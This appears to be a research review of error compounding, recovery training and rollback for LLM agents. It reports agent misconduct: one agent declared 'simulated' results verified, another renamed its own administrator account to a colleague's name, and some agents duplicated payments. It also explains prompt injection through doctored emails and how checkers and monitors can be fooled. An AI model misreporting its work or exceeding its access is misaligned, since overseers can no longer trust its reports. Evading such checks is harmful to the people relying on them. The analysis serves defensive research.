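In software engineering tasks, agents got a step wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. In computer use tasks, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%.

These figures look like severe compounding, but a simple model suggests something milder. Suppose the chance that a step is wrong depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. If one correct software step becomes wrong, the chance of an error at the next step rises from 0.030 to 0.404, which adds 0.374 errors on average. The effect on the step after that is 0.374², or 0.14, and then 0.05. The further errors add up to

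0.374 + 0.374² + 0.374³ + … = 0.374/(1 − 0.374) ≈ 0.60

In this model, one extra error causes about 0.6 further errors, nearly all within three steps. It behaves like the one-number model with a = 0.374, in which disturbances die out quickly. The expected total is 4.8 wrong steps in a run of 100 and 9.6 in a run of 200, so it grows linearly with run length. If errors were independent and each step had a 3% error rate, the totals would be 3 and 6. An agent that never recovered from its first mistake would get about 69 of 100 steps wrong at the same 3% rate.

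The table compares the model's predictions with the recorded totals.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Further errors caused by one extra error, in the model | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Share of steps that are wrong, predicted | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of steps that are wrong, observed | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Runs with no wrong step, predicted for a run of average length | 40% | 18% |
| Runs with no wrong step, observed | 54% | 55% |

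The chain predicts the average error rate well but greatly underestimates the number of computer-use runs without errors. Variation in run length explains only part of the gap. A run would have to be 11 steps long to have a 55% chance of containing no error, and the typical run was more than twice that length.

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, fit larger chains of this kind to agent runs. They advise testing whether history matters once the current state is known, and whether the rates change during a run. The error-free runs point to another problem, which is that the rates probably differ between runs. Some runs seem to go smoothly throughout, while others contain many errors.

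### Why so many runs fail after one mistake

A single error can ruin a task if the agent never reverses its effects. This may explain why 69.5% of runs with a mistake failed, even if a mistake leads to only about one further error.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent then wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first sign of the error came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository.

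An agent working in the wrong folder may take mostly steps that would be sensible in the right one. TRAVERSE's labels judge each decision by the evidence available at the time, so such a run could contain one wrong step, twenty correct ones and a failed task. The chain counts new wrong decisions but not the continuing harm from old ones. In 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was labeled "correct". Across all three domains, 588 failed runs (43% of all failures) had no marked first mistake. Rahman and colleagues think these failures built up gradually from several weak decisions.

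Task difficulty also matters, because a hard task can cause several errors and then make the agent fail for reasons unrelated to the first one. About half of the computer-use runs without a marked mistake failed anyway, so the first mistake can't account for the whole 69.5%.

### Why the association does not prove causation

Differences between tasks could produce the same step-to-step figures even if no error caused another. Suppose a tenth of all steps belong to very hard runs, in which each step has an independent 40% chance of being wrong, and agents make no errors in the other runs. A step would then be wrong 40% of the time after a wrong step and 2.5% of the time after a correct one, which is very close to the observed figures for software.

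The real runs were less sharply divided, since 46% of the software runs contained at least one wrong step. Task difficulty probably explains some of the association. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, found that every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. Part of that difference comes from the tasks, because tasks that few agents could solve produced longer runs whether or not the agent succeeded.

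Rahman and colleagues used a language model to classify the mistakes in each run as new or as results of earlier ones. Their figures imply about 1.2 resulting mistakes for every new one, which is close to the chain's estimate of 1.1 for computer use, where about 90% of the mistakes occurred. The agreement is encouraging, but the language model had only the record of each run, so it could easily label a mistake as the result of an earlier one just because it came later.

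The figure of 0.6 could therefore be too high, because it includes the effect of difficulty. It could also be too low, because in the chain, earlier errors have no effect after a single correct step. If an agent writes a wrong number to a file and uses it ten steps later, the chain counts the two errors as unrelated.

An experiment could settle whether a mistake causes later errors. Researchers would make copies of an ordinary run at a point just before a correct step, let the agent continue normally in some, and insert a typical mistake in the others. They would then count the later errors in each group. Because both groups would have the same task and history, task difficulty could not explain a difference between them.

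### Errors that agents repair

Recovery can also mean repairing a particular error, whether or not the agent finishes the task. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) applied this definition to 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs. Without outside help, agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. A typical repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the longest took 78.

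In 727 runs with errors, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired only some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. A single unrepaired error may often be enough to block a task, so that repairing the others helps little. This is more consistent with lasting damage from individual errors than with a growing number of new errors.

A run with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, while the other groups include runs with only one, so the partly repaired runs may involve harder tasks. And 40% of the runs in which the agent repaired every recorded error still failed, so the recorded errors don't explain all the failures.

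Repairing one error may help agents repair later ones. After a successful repair, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. However, an error that was easy to repair once may simply have been easy to repair again.

Recovery rates can look much higher when only successful runs are counted. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of interactive puzzles, language models recovered from 728 of 822 failed attempts, or 89%. Those attempts all came from runs that eventually succeeded, so most of them had to end in recovery. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful terminal runs had recovered from at least one error, but among all runs with an error, including those that failed, only about 27% succeeded.

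Zhao and colleagues also found that the decisive error in a failed run typically came at step 7, and that the agent typically had one more step in which to recover. They identified these points in hindsight, calling a run "unrecoverable" from the point after which the agent did not recover. Agents saw signs of error about equally often in successful and failed runs. But before the run became unrecoverable in this sense, agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

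Newer models appear to recover from errors more often. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors, compared with 43.8% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *RepoLaunch* (2026), fewer than 4% of failures by recent coding models involved a loop of failed edits, compared with 23.4% in earlier work on GPT-4. The software and computer-use runs in TRAVERSE came from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so its figures may understate how well today's best agents recover. Small models can still be poor at recovering. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.7% of its wrong steps.

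### The constant-failure-rate model

The simplest model of long tasks has neither recovery nor compounding. Each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the run. The success rate after H steps is then p^H. Sinha and colleagues give the resulting formula for the length at which it reaches one half:

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

For p = 0.99, the success rate falls below one half at 69 steps. For p = 0.999, it does so at 693.

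The model can allow for recovery if p includes only errors that the agent fails to repair. An agent that errs at 3% of steps and repairs two thirds of those errors makes an unrepaired error at 1% of steps, so its chance of success also falls to one half at 69 steps. If it repaired five sixths of its errors, it could run for about twice as many steps before its chance fell that low.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to data from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. He measured a task's length by the time a human needs to do it. The model predicts that an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks will succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

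A constant failure rate implies that an agent can succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In METR's own paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that they had to be four to six times shorter. Hamilton (2026) therefore fitted a more flexible curve:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

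t is the task's length and s sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the failure rate probably falls during a task.

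A falling rate would be evidence against compounding, which should make failure more likely as errors build up. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure per step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average rate among runs that have not yet failed is 5.5% at first, 2.2% after 20 steps and 1.1% after 50, because the hard tasks fail early. The rate never changes within any task. (Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.)

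*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that the kinds of curves fitted to these data cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely researchers measure them. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the failure rate is constant within a task, two 30-minute runs are as likely to both succeed as one 60-minute run on an equally difficult task. If the rate rises during a task, the two shorter runs are more likely to both succeed than the longer run is to succeed.

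METR's repeated runs gave no clear evidence that the rate fell for any model. In the older of two data releases, the runs suggested that it rose for the five strongest models. In the newer release, the main analysis suggested a rise for nine of the ten strongest models, but there was no such sign for any of them when the analysis included only tasks that people had timed.

These results depend partly on the assumption that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same for long tasks as for short ones. Even a real rise might mean only that difficulty for an AI agent increases faster than the time a human needs. METR's data therefore don't show whether errors compound. Zhao recommends running agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

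### Whether natural errors can stand in for adversarial ones

Natural errors provide evidence about attacks when the agent's later behavior depends on its situation and not on how that situation arose. An attacker could deliberately cause some common errors. Zhao and colleagues attributed 30.7% of the decisive errors in failed runs to assumptions the agent had not checked. In one run, the terminal displayed a message that sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, was not installed. The agent wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder and created it elsewhere. An attacker who could plant a misleading message could cause a similar mistake.

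Recovery rates for ordinary errors are harder to apply to planted ones. A lack of necessary knowledge accounted for another 24.0% of those errors, and it may also keep the agent from repairing them. A planted error could be easier to repair if the agent understands the task well. But the published rates are averages over errors that happened to occur, and an attacker can search for the rare error that the agent won't repair. In the patch-removal experiment, robots recovered far less often from an attacker's errors than from random errors of the same size.

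An attacker may also remove the feedback that makes recovery possible. The 72% success rate after mistakes in software tasks depends partly on tests that expose those mistakes. An attacker could choose an error that the tests don't cover or alter the test results that the agent reads.

The two-state calculation also assumes that the outside cause disappears after one error, but a doctored email can stay in an office assistant's prompt. If the email raised the chance of an error after a correct step from 3% to 6%, and the 40.4% rate after a wrong step stayed the same, the expected number of errors over 100 steps would rise from 4.8 to about 9.1. That number would still grow linearly with the number of steps.

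## Trials of training agents to recover

In the records of ordinary runs, agents that made a mistake went on to solve fewer than a third of their tasks. Training might raise that share. DAgger trains an agent in the situations its own actions lead to, with an expert showing how to continue from each one. Its error bound grows only linearly with the horizon. For a language-model agent (the *student*), the expert can be a stronger model (the *teacher*) instead of a person. The student's situation includes the whole history in the prompt, so its mistaken reasoning is part of the situation even if no file has changed.

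### Mixing the student's turns with the teacher's

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models to fix bugs in software. They collected training runs as follows:

1. Before each turn, a random draw decides whether the teacher or the student acts.
2. The teacher writes the response it would give at that point, whichever model is to act.
3. The environment carries out the chosen model's action, and the next turn begins.
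4. After a batch of 512 tasks, the student trains to reproduce the teacher's response at every turn, including those where the student acted.

The teacher takes every turn in the first of five rounds, 80% of turns in the second, and 60% in each of the last three.

They compared this method with ordinary behavior cloning, which imitates successful teacher runs, and with *on-policy distillation*. In on-policy distillation, the student controls the whole run and learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each token the student wrote. The table shows the share of bugs fixed by students with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

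| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitation of successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Random mix of turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The random mix did best for both students, but it beat on-policy distillation by only about 17 or 18 tasks, which could be chance for either student alone.

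A second measurement is closer to the quantity in DAgger's bound, which is the learner's error rate in the states it reaches by itself. Li and colleagues let 4B students work alone on 100 tasks and measured the average KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's token probabilities in the states the student reached. With imitation, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 early in training but later rose to about 0.126. With the random mix, it stayed near 0.10.

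However, the student rarely gets far off course during this training. When the teacher takes 60% of turns, the chance that the student controls any given five turns in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The training data therefore contain few examples of how to continue after a long series of the student's own mistakes. The experiments used ordinary software tasks, without an attacker.

### Handing the run to an expert

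In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the student work alone for longer. The student controls the run until a randomly chosen turn, at most the thirtieth, and then the expert finishes it. The expert sees the student's history but isn't told that another model produced it. In one run, the student searched for a bug for 29 turns without finding it. The expert then found the bug and wrote and tested a fix.

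The training data included only runs whose final repair passed all the tests, and excluded runs with long repetitive loops. The student trained only on the expert's turns. Training on 3,000 complete expert runs raised a 32-billion-parameter student from 31.2% to 36.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and training on 961 handover runs and 2,000 complete expert runs raised it to 40.0%. Successful runs can still contain many steps that an agent should not imitate, and including the student's own turns in the training reduced the result to 31.8%, almost erasing the gain.

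Lauffer and colleagues also report that later handovers help more, but the earliest and latest groups differed by 1.6 percentage points, or eight tasks out of 500. They acknowledge that the method lacks DAgger's guarantee, because the expert's actions produce the states after the handover. The main evaluation did not include an attacker.

To measure distribution shift directly, the researchers collected 50 runs from each model on ten tasks. A separate model converted the whole history up to each turn into 4,096 numbers, giving similar texts similar numbers. The researchers then measured the distance at each turn between the student's histories and those of the expert whose runs it had trained on. This distance narrowed slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until about turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Different groups of the expert's runs stayed close together, so random variation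 can't explain the gap.

This is direct evidence of distribution shift in language-model agents, but it doesn't show that errors compound. The history keeps every earlier turn, so the gap can grow even if the student differs from the expert by the same amount each turn. The measure also counts harmless differences in wording or approach.

Training on teacher takeovers does not always beat imitating complete teacher runs. Ishmam and Marino (2026) compared the two methods on web tasks in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on 25.6% of tasks after training on takeovers and 29.8% after imitating complete runs. A small Gemma model did better with takeovers, succeeding on 34.3% of tasks compared with 29.4% after imitation.

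Their own method, WebKD, starts from runs that the student failed. The teacher finds the first mistake and rewrites every response from there on, using the pages the student saw. It also rewrites the student's reasoning and notes, because the agent reads them again at later steps. This raised the Qwen model's success rate to 41.1%. The rate was only 33.0% when the teacher wrote its corrections in its own style instead of the student's. Part of the gain from recovery training can therefore come from text that is easier for the student to learn rather than from better coverage of its mistakes. The main experiments tested changed website designs but no attacks.

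### Correcting only the first error

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCoRe, a method in which the student model does most of the recovery itself. The student attempts a task alone, and the teacher model reads the whole run afterwards. If the answer is wrong, the teacher finds the first error and replaces only that step. The student then continues from the corrected step. If it fails again, the teacher corrects the next error, up to five attempts. A corrected run becomes training data only if the student reaches the right answer.

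Lyu and colleagues argue that DAgger is unsuitable for language-model agents because the teacher has to judge each step before its consequences are known. Li and colleagues' results show that this objection is too strong, at least for software tasks. Waiting for the outcome does, however, filter out many of the teacher's own mistakes.

The student then goes through reinforcement learning in which each run starts just before a recorded error. It earns a reward for completing the task, or a smaller one for reproducing the teacher's correction. On eight sets of mathematical and factual questions, a student with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.0 points after imitating complete teacher runs, 46.1 after training on corrected runs, and 52.3 after the reinforcement stage. Its teacher, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 51.1. Imitation followed by a standard form of reinforcement learning gave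 48.2. None of these tests included an attacker.

The theoretical claim is a bound on mistakes that grows linearly with the number of steps, like DAgger's. If the student disagrees with the teacher with probability at most ε in the situations the student itself reaches, it makes at most Hε mistakes on average over H steps. The bound for behavior cloning is εH(H−1)/2.

The linear bound adds up the error rates at each step. It assumes that the student has a low error rate in the situations it reaches by its own actions, and doesn't prove that correcting first errors will make that rate low. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the result is conditional on its assumptions, and that their method depends on the quality of the teacher and doesn't eliminate compounding errors.

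The bound also limits only the number of mistakes, not the harm they do. A version in the appendix is stated for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, which is too general. Suppose a student has a 0.001 chance at each step of making an irreversible mistake, after which even the teacher could do nothing useful. The student and teacher never disagree after that mistake, so the bound over 100 steps is 0.1 lost steps. The average loss is actually nearly 5, as in the earlier calculation for a robot that never returns to its path.

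The experiments provide little evidence about growth with the horizon, because no run lasted more than eight steps. At that length, the linear and quadratic bounds differ by a factor of only 3.5.

### When the teacher is unreliable

All these methods assume that the teacher knows how to continue from the student's mistakes. Suppose a student checking invoices has overwritten half the spreadsheet. A teacher that never makes this mistake may be no better than the student at repairing the damage.

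Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, express this problem as a bound. Training should ideally use the best possible response in every history the student will reach, but in practice it uses the teacher's response in whatever histories the training data contain. At each step, the difference between the ideal and actual training objectives is at most

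2B·(distance between the student's histories and the training histories) + (average error from trusting the teacher on the training histories)

B is the largest possible value of the training loss, and the distance is the total variation distance. Training on the student's own histories makes the first term zero but may increase the second. Training on the teacher's histories does the reverse.

Their method, *prefix replay*, gives the student the history of a recorded teacher run up to some step, lets it write the next response, and trains it towards the teacher's probabilities for that response. The method never carries out this response, so training needs no live environment. The student would be less likely to reach the teacher's history as a run goes on, so the method favours early steps, selecting step *t* with probability proportional to 0.6^t. In a long run, about 78% of the training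 then falls on the first three steps and only 0.4% on the tenth.

On mathematical problems, students averaged higher scores with prefix replay than with on-policy distillation in all four pairings of student and teacher, by 0.3 to 2.7 points. On search tasks, the two methods performed about equally. Liao and colleagues suggest that prefix replay helps most when the teacher is much stronger than the student, because a stronger teacher is less reliable in the student's histories. Their results don't clearly show this. For the same student, the gain was 2.1 points with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 2.7 with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 1.4 with the strongest teacher, which had 30 billion parameters.

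Another of their experiments, which kept the same teacher but took the recorded histories from different models, better supports the concern about reliability. The student learned most when the histories came from the teacher itself, and less when they came from larger or stronger models. A teacher's guidance therefore seems less useful in unfamiliar histories, even when they contain fewer mistakes.

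Prefix replay avoids this problem by keeping the student out of those histories. As a result, the student gets no practice at continuing after its own earlier mistakes and very little late in a run. An agent trained this way may make fewer mistakes without recovering from them any better. The main experiments measured accuracy on ordinary mathematical and search tasks, not performance under attack.

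### Training under deliberate disturbance

*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPrPO, which causes mistakes by disturbing the agent during reinforcement learning, whereas the methods described so far use mistakes the student makes on its own. SPrPO multiplies signals inside the model by random factors close to one while the agent attempts a task, and the agent earns its usual reward if it succeeds. This resembles noise injection for robots, except that the noise enters the model's internal calculations and no expert demonstrates the corrections.

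SPrPO uses random disturbances rather than adversarial ones because random noise requires no search for the most harmful disturbance and makes training more stable. An adversarial disturbance pushes hardest on the signals to which the agent is most sensitive, and a single wrong action early in a long task can ruin the run. In tests, an adversarial disturbance at a scale of 0.1 made performance collapse, so the researchers reduced it to 0.005 for the comparison. SPrPO instead adds less noise to the signals that affect the agent most.

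The table gives success rates on WebShop, a simulated online shop, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Disturbance during training | Undisturbed test | Random internal noise | A fifth of internal channels removed | Weights rounded to 6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 18.7% | 2.3% | 45.2% |
| Equal random noise | 50.6% | 17.9% | 0.3% | 39.8% |
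| Adversarial | 52.3% | 15.2% | 0.6% | 34.9% |
| SPrPO | 60.0% | 30.1% | 12.4% | 55.7% |

SPrPO helped in every test, including those with two kinds of model compression not used in its training. Training with equal random noise didn't help, even when the test used the same kind of noise. The weak result for adversarial training is less informative because Wang and colleagues tested only one simple version and had to make the disturbance very small.

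These gains may reflect resistance to the disturbance more than recovery from it. The disturbance lasted the whole test run, so an agent could score better because the noise changed fewer of its actions. Stopping the disturbance partway through, as in the patch-removal experiment on robots, would separate the two effects.

The tests covered noise and compression, but not deliberate attacks. The theoretical guarantee is also unsuited to attacks, because it allows large losses in a small share of random disturbances. If that share is 5%, an attacker who could choose the disturbance would pick one from that 5%. In practice, an attacker usually changes what the agent reads and cannot directly control its internal signals.

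### Situations that an attacker selects

Training on an agent's own mistakes lowers only its average error rate, so it can leave rare weaknesses in place, such as the one that made the robot hit the wall whenever it saw a fire extinguisher on its left. If the situation that triggers such a weakness arises in one ordinary run in 10,000, there is a 77% chance that it never appears in the 2,560 runs Li and colleagues collected over five rounds.

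Training still gives some protection against an attack that makes no situation more than C times as likely as it was in training, because the agent's error rate can then rise at most C-fold. If the error rate in training is 0.1% and C is 10, the error rate under attack is at most 1%. In the example of the rare situation, C is 10,000, so the limit is useless.

How training data is selected can widen this gap. Lauffer and colleagues discarded a handover run if the expert failed to fix the bug, which happened in 38% of runs on one set of tasks and 88% on a harder set. SCoRe's first training stage leaves out tasks that the student can't solve after repeated corrections, although some of them return in the reinforcement stage. Students therefore see few examples of the situations that are hardest to recover from, which are the ones an attacker has the most reason to seek out.

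An attack can also mislead the teacher. In the SciARP experiments on altered problems, even strong models usually carried false information to the end of the task. If the office assistant's teacher reads the same doctored invoice as the student, it may recommend the same wrong payment, and training would reinforce the error. The recovery adapter for robots avoided this problem because its target actions came from a policy that saw the scene without the adversarial patch. The office assistant's teacher could work from the original invoice.

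Some evidence suggests that recovery training carries over to new conditions. The Qwen model that Ishmam and Marino trained on its corrected failures succeeded on 41% of tasks with the familiar website design and 35% to 39% with five designs it had not seen. An attacker's false information may also cause common mistakes that the agent has already learned to repair, such as working in the wrong folder. But nobody chose the five new designs to make this particular agent fail.

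The closest evidence about attackers comes from research on robots. In the patch-removal study, training on some adversarial patches also helped protect against others, but training on ordinary image distortions did not protect against patches.

A similar experiment on language-model agents would compare a student trained by plain imitation with one trained on its own mistakes. Researchers would search separately for the false information that most harms each student, remove it after a few steps, and measure how often each student still completed the task. Using the same false information for both would be easier, but the second student could then look safer only because the attack was designed for the first.

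## Trials of detecting and undoing damage during a run

An operator can watch a run, stop it when something looks wrong, and return it to a *checkpoint*, a saved state of the environment and the agent. How much this helps depends on how soon the operator notices the damage and how much of it restoring the checkpoint can undo.

### A three-state model

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run recovers with probability r, fails irreversibly with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. For example, the office assistant's run is contaminated once the assistant accepts a false account number, and the run fails if the assistant then pays money into that account.

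The average time to failure follows from two facts. A clean run lasts 1/q steps on average before contamination. A contaminated run stays that way for 1/(r+b) steps on average, then becomes clean again with probability r/(r+b). Together these imply that a run which starts clean fails after an average of

(q + b + r)/(q·b)

steps. The table uses q = 3% and b = 5%, the values that Wang and colleagues chose as an illustration. The last column sets q to 100%, as if an attacker contaminated the run again whenever it was clean.

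| Recovery chance per step | Average steps to failure | Chance of surviving 100 steps | Chance that one contamination ends in failure | Average steps to failure under constant attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 11% | 100% | 21 |
| 25% | 220 | 64% | 17% | 26 |
| 50% | 387 | 77% | 9% | 31 |

A 50% chance of recovery makes runs last seven times as long when contamination is rare, but it adds only ten steps under constant attack, because each recovery then lasts a single step.

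A 50% chance of repair per step is probably optimistic. In ordinary runs, agents repaired about 33% of their errors in web tasks and 55% in desktop tasks. If all the other errors led to failure at 5% per step, the chance of repair per step, r, would be only about 2% to 6%, and the average run would last 70 to 94 steps.

Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on the recovery rate, r. Their equation is correct, but it shows that the contamination and failure rates matter about as much. Doubling r from 25% to 50% raises the average lifetime from 220 steps to 387. Halving the contamination rate instead raises it to 420, and halving the failure rate raises it to 407.

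### Which safeguards would reach which errors

To find out what could have stopped real failures, Wang and colleagues had Claude, a language model, read 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. The agents were answering questions and programming, and no attacker was involved. In the larger of the two collections of runs, the error typically entered 18% of the way through the run.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in another 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify an answer noted that some distances were "simulated", then reported the result as verified.

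Claude judged which safeguards could have both seen each error and acted on it:

- an independent judge that reads evidence the agent has not used (74% of runs);
- a contract, fixed at the start, that states the goal, the limits and what counts as finished (67%);
- a fresh check of the environment before the agent acts on a belief (43%);
- a rule that stops a stalled or repetitive run (40%);
- a record of where each stored fact came from (38%).

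Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the error came from the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and the agent would probably have repeated the error after the restore.

Nobody reran the tasks with these safeguards in place, so the percentages estimate how many failures the safeguards could apply to, not how many they would prevent. Agents responded to a problem in 34 of the runs and never fully removed the error, but the sample contains only failed runs, so it would leave out most runs in which a response worked.

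### How long damage can last between checks

Suppose a checker examines the run every m steps and misses a fraction β of contaminations, independently each time. When it finds one, the operator restores a checkpoint from before the attack. An attack that lands just after a check lasts m steps until the next one, and every miss adds another m. The checker needs 1/(1−β) attempts on average, so the attack survives for an average of

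m/(1−β)

steps. For m = 10 and β = 0.3, that is about 14 steps. An attack at a random moment lasts about 9, because the next check is usually closer.

The formula does not depend on the run's length, so a single attack lasts about 14 steps on average whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000. If the run loses at most one point per contaminated step, it loses at most about 14 points per attack on average, plus the time to redo the discarded work. Losses from several attacks add up, though, and an attacker who strikes after every restore can stop the run from making any progress.

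Limiting how long an attack lasts is enough to limit the damage only if the damage per step is bounded. In the one-number model with a = 1.1, a displacement grows 2.6-fold in ten steps. If checks run every ten steps and each misses an attack with probability β = 0.3, a displacement of 0.01 grows to about 0.08 on average before it is caught. This average stays bounded only while β·a^m is below 1, where m is the number of steps between checks, so checks can be at most 12 steps apart. With 13 steps between checks, the rare attacks that escape many checks in a row do so much harm that the average grows exponentially with the horizon.

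A check can also come too late. If a contaminated run has a 5% chance of irreversible failure at each step, checks ten steps apart let about 49% of contaminations end in failure before the checker catches them. Checking every step reduces this to about 7%. (In the patch-removal experiment on robots, a delay of less than two seconds made the repair much less effective.)

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If 1% of checks on a clean run raise a false alarm, a run of 1,000 steps with a check every ten steps has a 63% chance of at least one. With a check at every step, a false alarm is almost certain.

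### When a restore is not enough

The 14-step figure is based on each check having an independent 70% chance of catching the attack. An attacker who has fooled the checker once will often fool it again, because the checker reads the same false evidence each time. Adding more checkers helps little if they all rely on that evidence. Wang and colleagues cite Zanolini's tests of payment monitors in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), where every reliable deception worked through a source that several monitors shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

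A missed contamination can also get into the checkpoints. If the operator keeps only the latest checkpoint, a single miss overwrites the clean copy, which happens in 30% of attacks when β = 0.3. Keeping the last three reduces this to 2.7%, but the operator then has to work out which of them is clean.

Restoring a clean copy of the environment is not enough if altered text remains in the agent's context or memory. Suppose the office assistant has entered a false exchange rate in a spreadsheet after reading a doctored email. If the operator restores the spreadsheet but leaves the email in the prompt, the assistant may enter the same rate again. Restoring the prompt too helps only if someone removes the email from the inbox, because otherwise the assistant will read it again.

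Some actions have effects that restoring a checkpoint cannot undo. In one recorded run in a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account renamed.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can repeat the damage. An agent that has already paid an invoice may have no record of the payment after the restore, so it pays again. According to Wang and colleagues' review of research on rollback, *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated double payment and unauthorized mail forwarding in its study of five agent frameworks. Duplicates also occur without a restore. In UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark of recovery, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation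 duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every write was given a unique key that let the receiving service recognize a repeat.

Several systems from 2026 try to make rollback safer. Cordon holds outgoing actions in a queue until it has checked their combined effect, so the operator can discard them before anyone outside receives them. AgentRewind saves the agent's context and environment together, then gives the resumed agent information about the previous attempt. Planarian records a compensating action for each remote change and carries it out on rollback. This fails if no such action exists or if the action doesn't succeed, for example because a bank refuses to reverse a payment. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the systems they reviewed removes the need to check with outside services which actions have already taken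 effect.

### Finding the first mistake

To choose the right checkpoint, the operator has to know roughly when the run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested whether six large models could find the first mistake in the human-labeled runs in TRAVERSE. The best model found it exactly in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. On a set of much shorter science runs, the best result was 63.2%.

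An operator can undo a mistake without knowing the exact step where it happened. GPT-5.5 identified that step in only 21.9% of the software runs but came within three steps of it in 48.7%. An operator who went back three steps further than the model suggested would therefore reach a clean state in at least 48.7% of failed runs, though some good work would have to be repeated.

The models were also unreliable at the easier task of deciding whether a run contained a mistake. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of failed software runs, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of correct runs but missed 68% of the failures. A checker working during a run would have less information than these models, which judged finished runs and could see the consequences of each step.

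Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, on about 1,900 labeled runs. They used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified (75.6% to 78.0%) and on the science benchmark BixBench (50.1% to 53.2%). The starting figures for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified are the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 in single attempts. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified in single attempts, so the gain over the best single agent there was only 1.2 percentage points.

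Choosing among several attempts at a task needs no rollback, but the operator pays for every attempt. Each attempt must also run in its own copy of the environment, or an office assistant that tries a task five times may pay the same invoice five times. The method also needs at least one attempt to go well, and a doctored email can mislead all of them in the same way, whereas ordinary mistakes vary between attempts.

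### How the agent learns that something failed

Detecting an error helps only if the agent responds properly. After a tool call fails, an agent should retry if the fault is temporary, correct the call if the input was wrong, and stop if it lacks permission. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether this choice depends on where the error message appears in the conversation, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

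When the researchers left the error in the tool's output, five of the first six models repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary faults. The same five nearly always acted correctly after both temporary and correctable faults when the researchers instead deleted the failed call and described the error in a note in the user's message.

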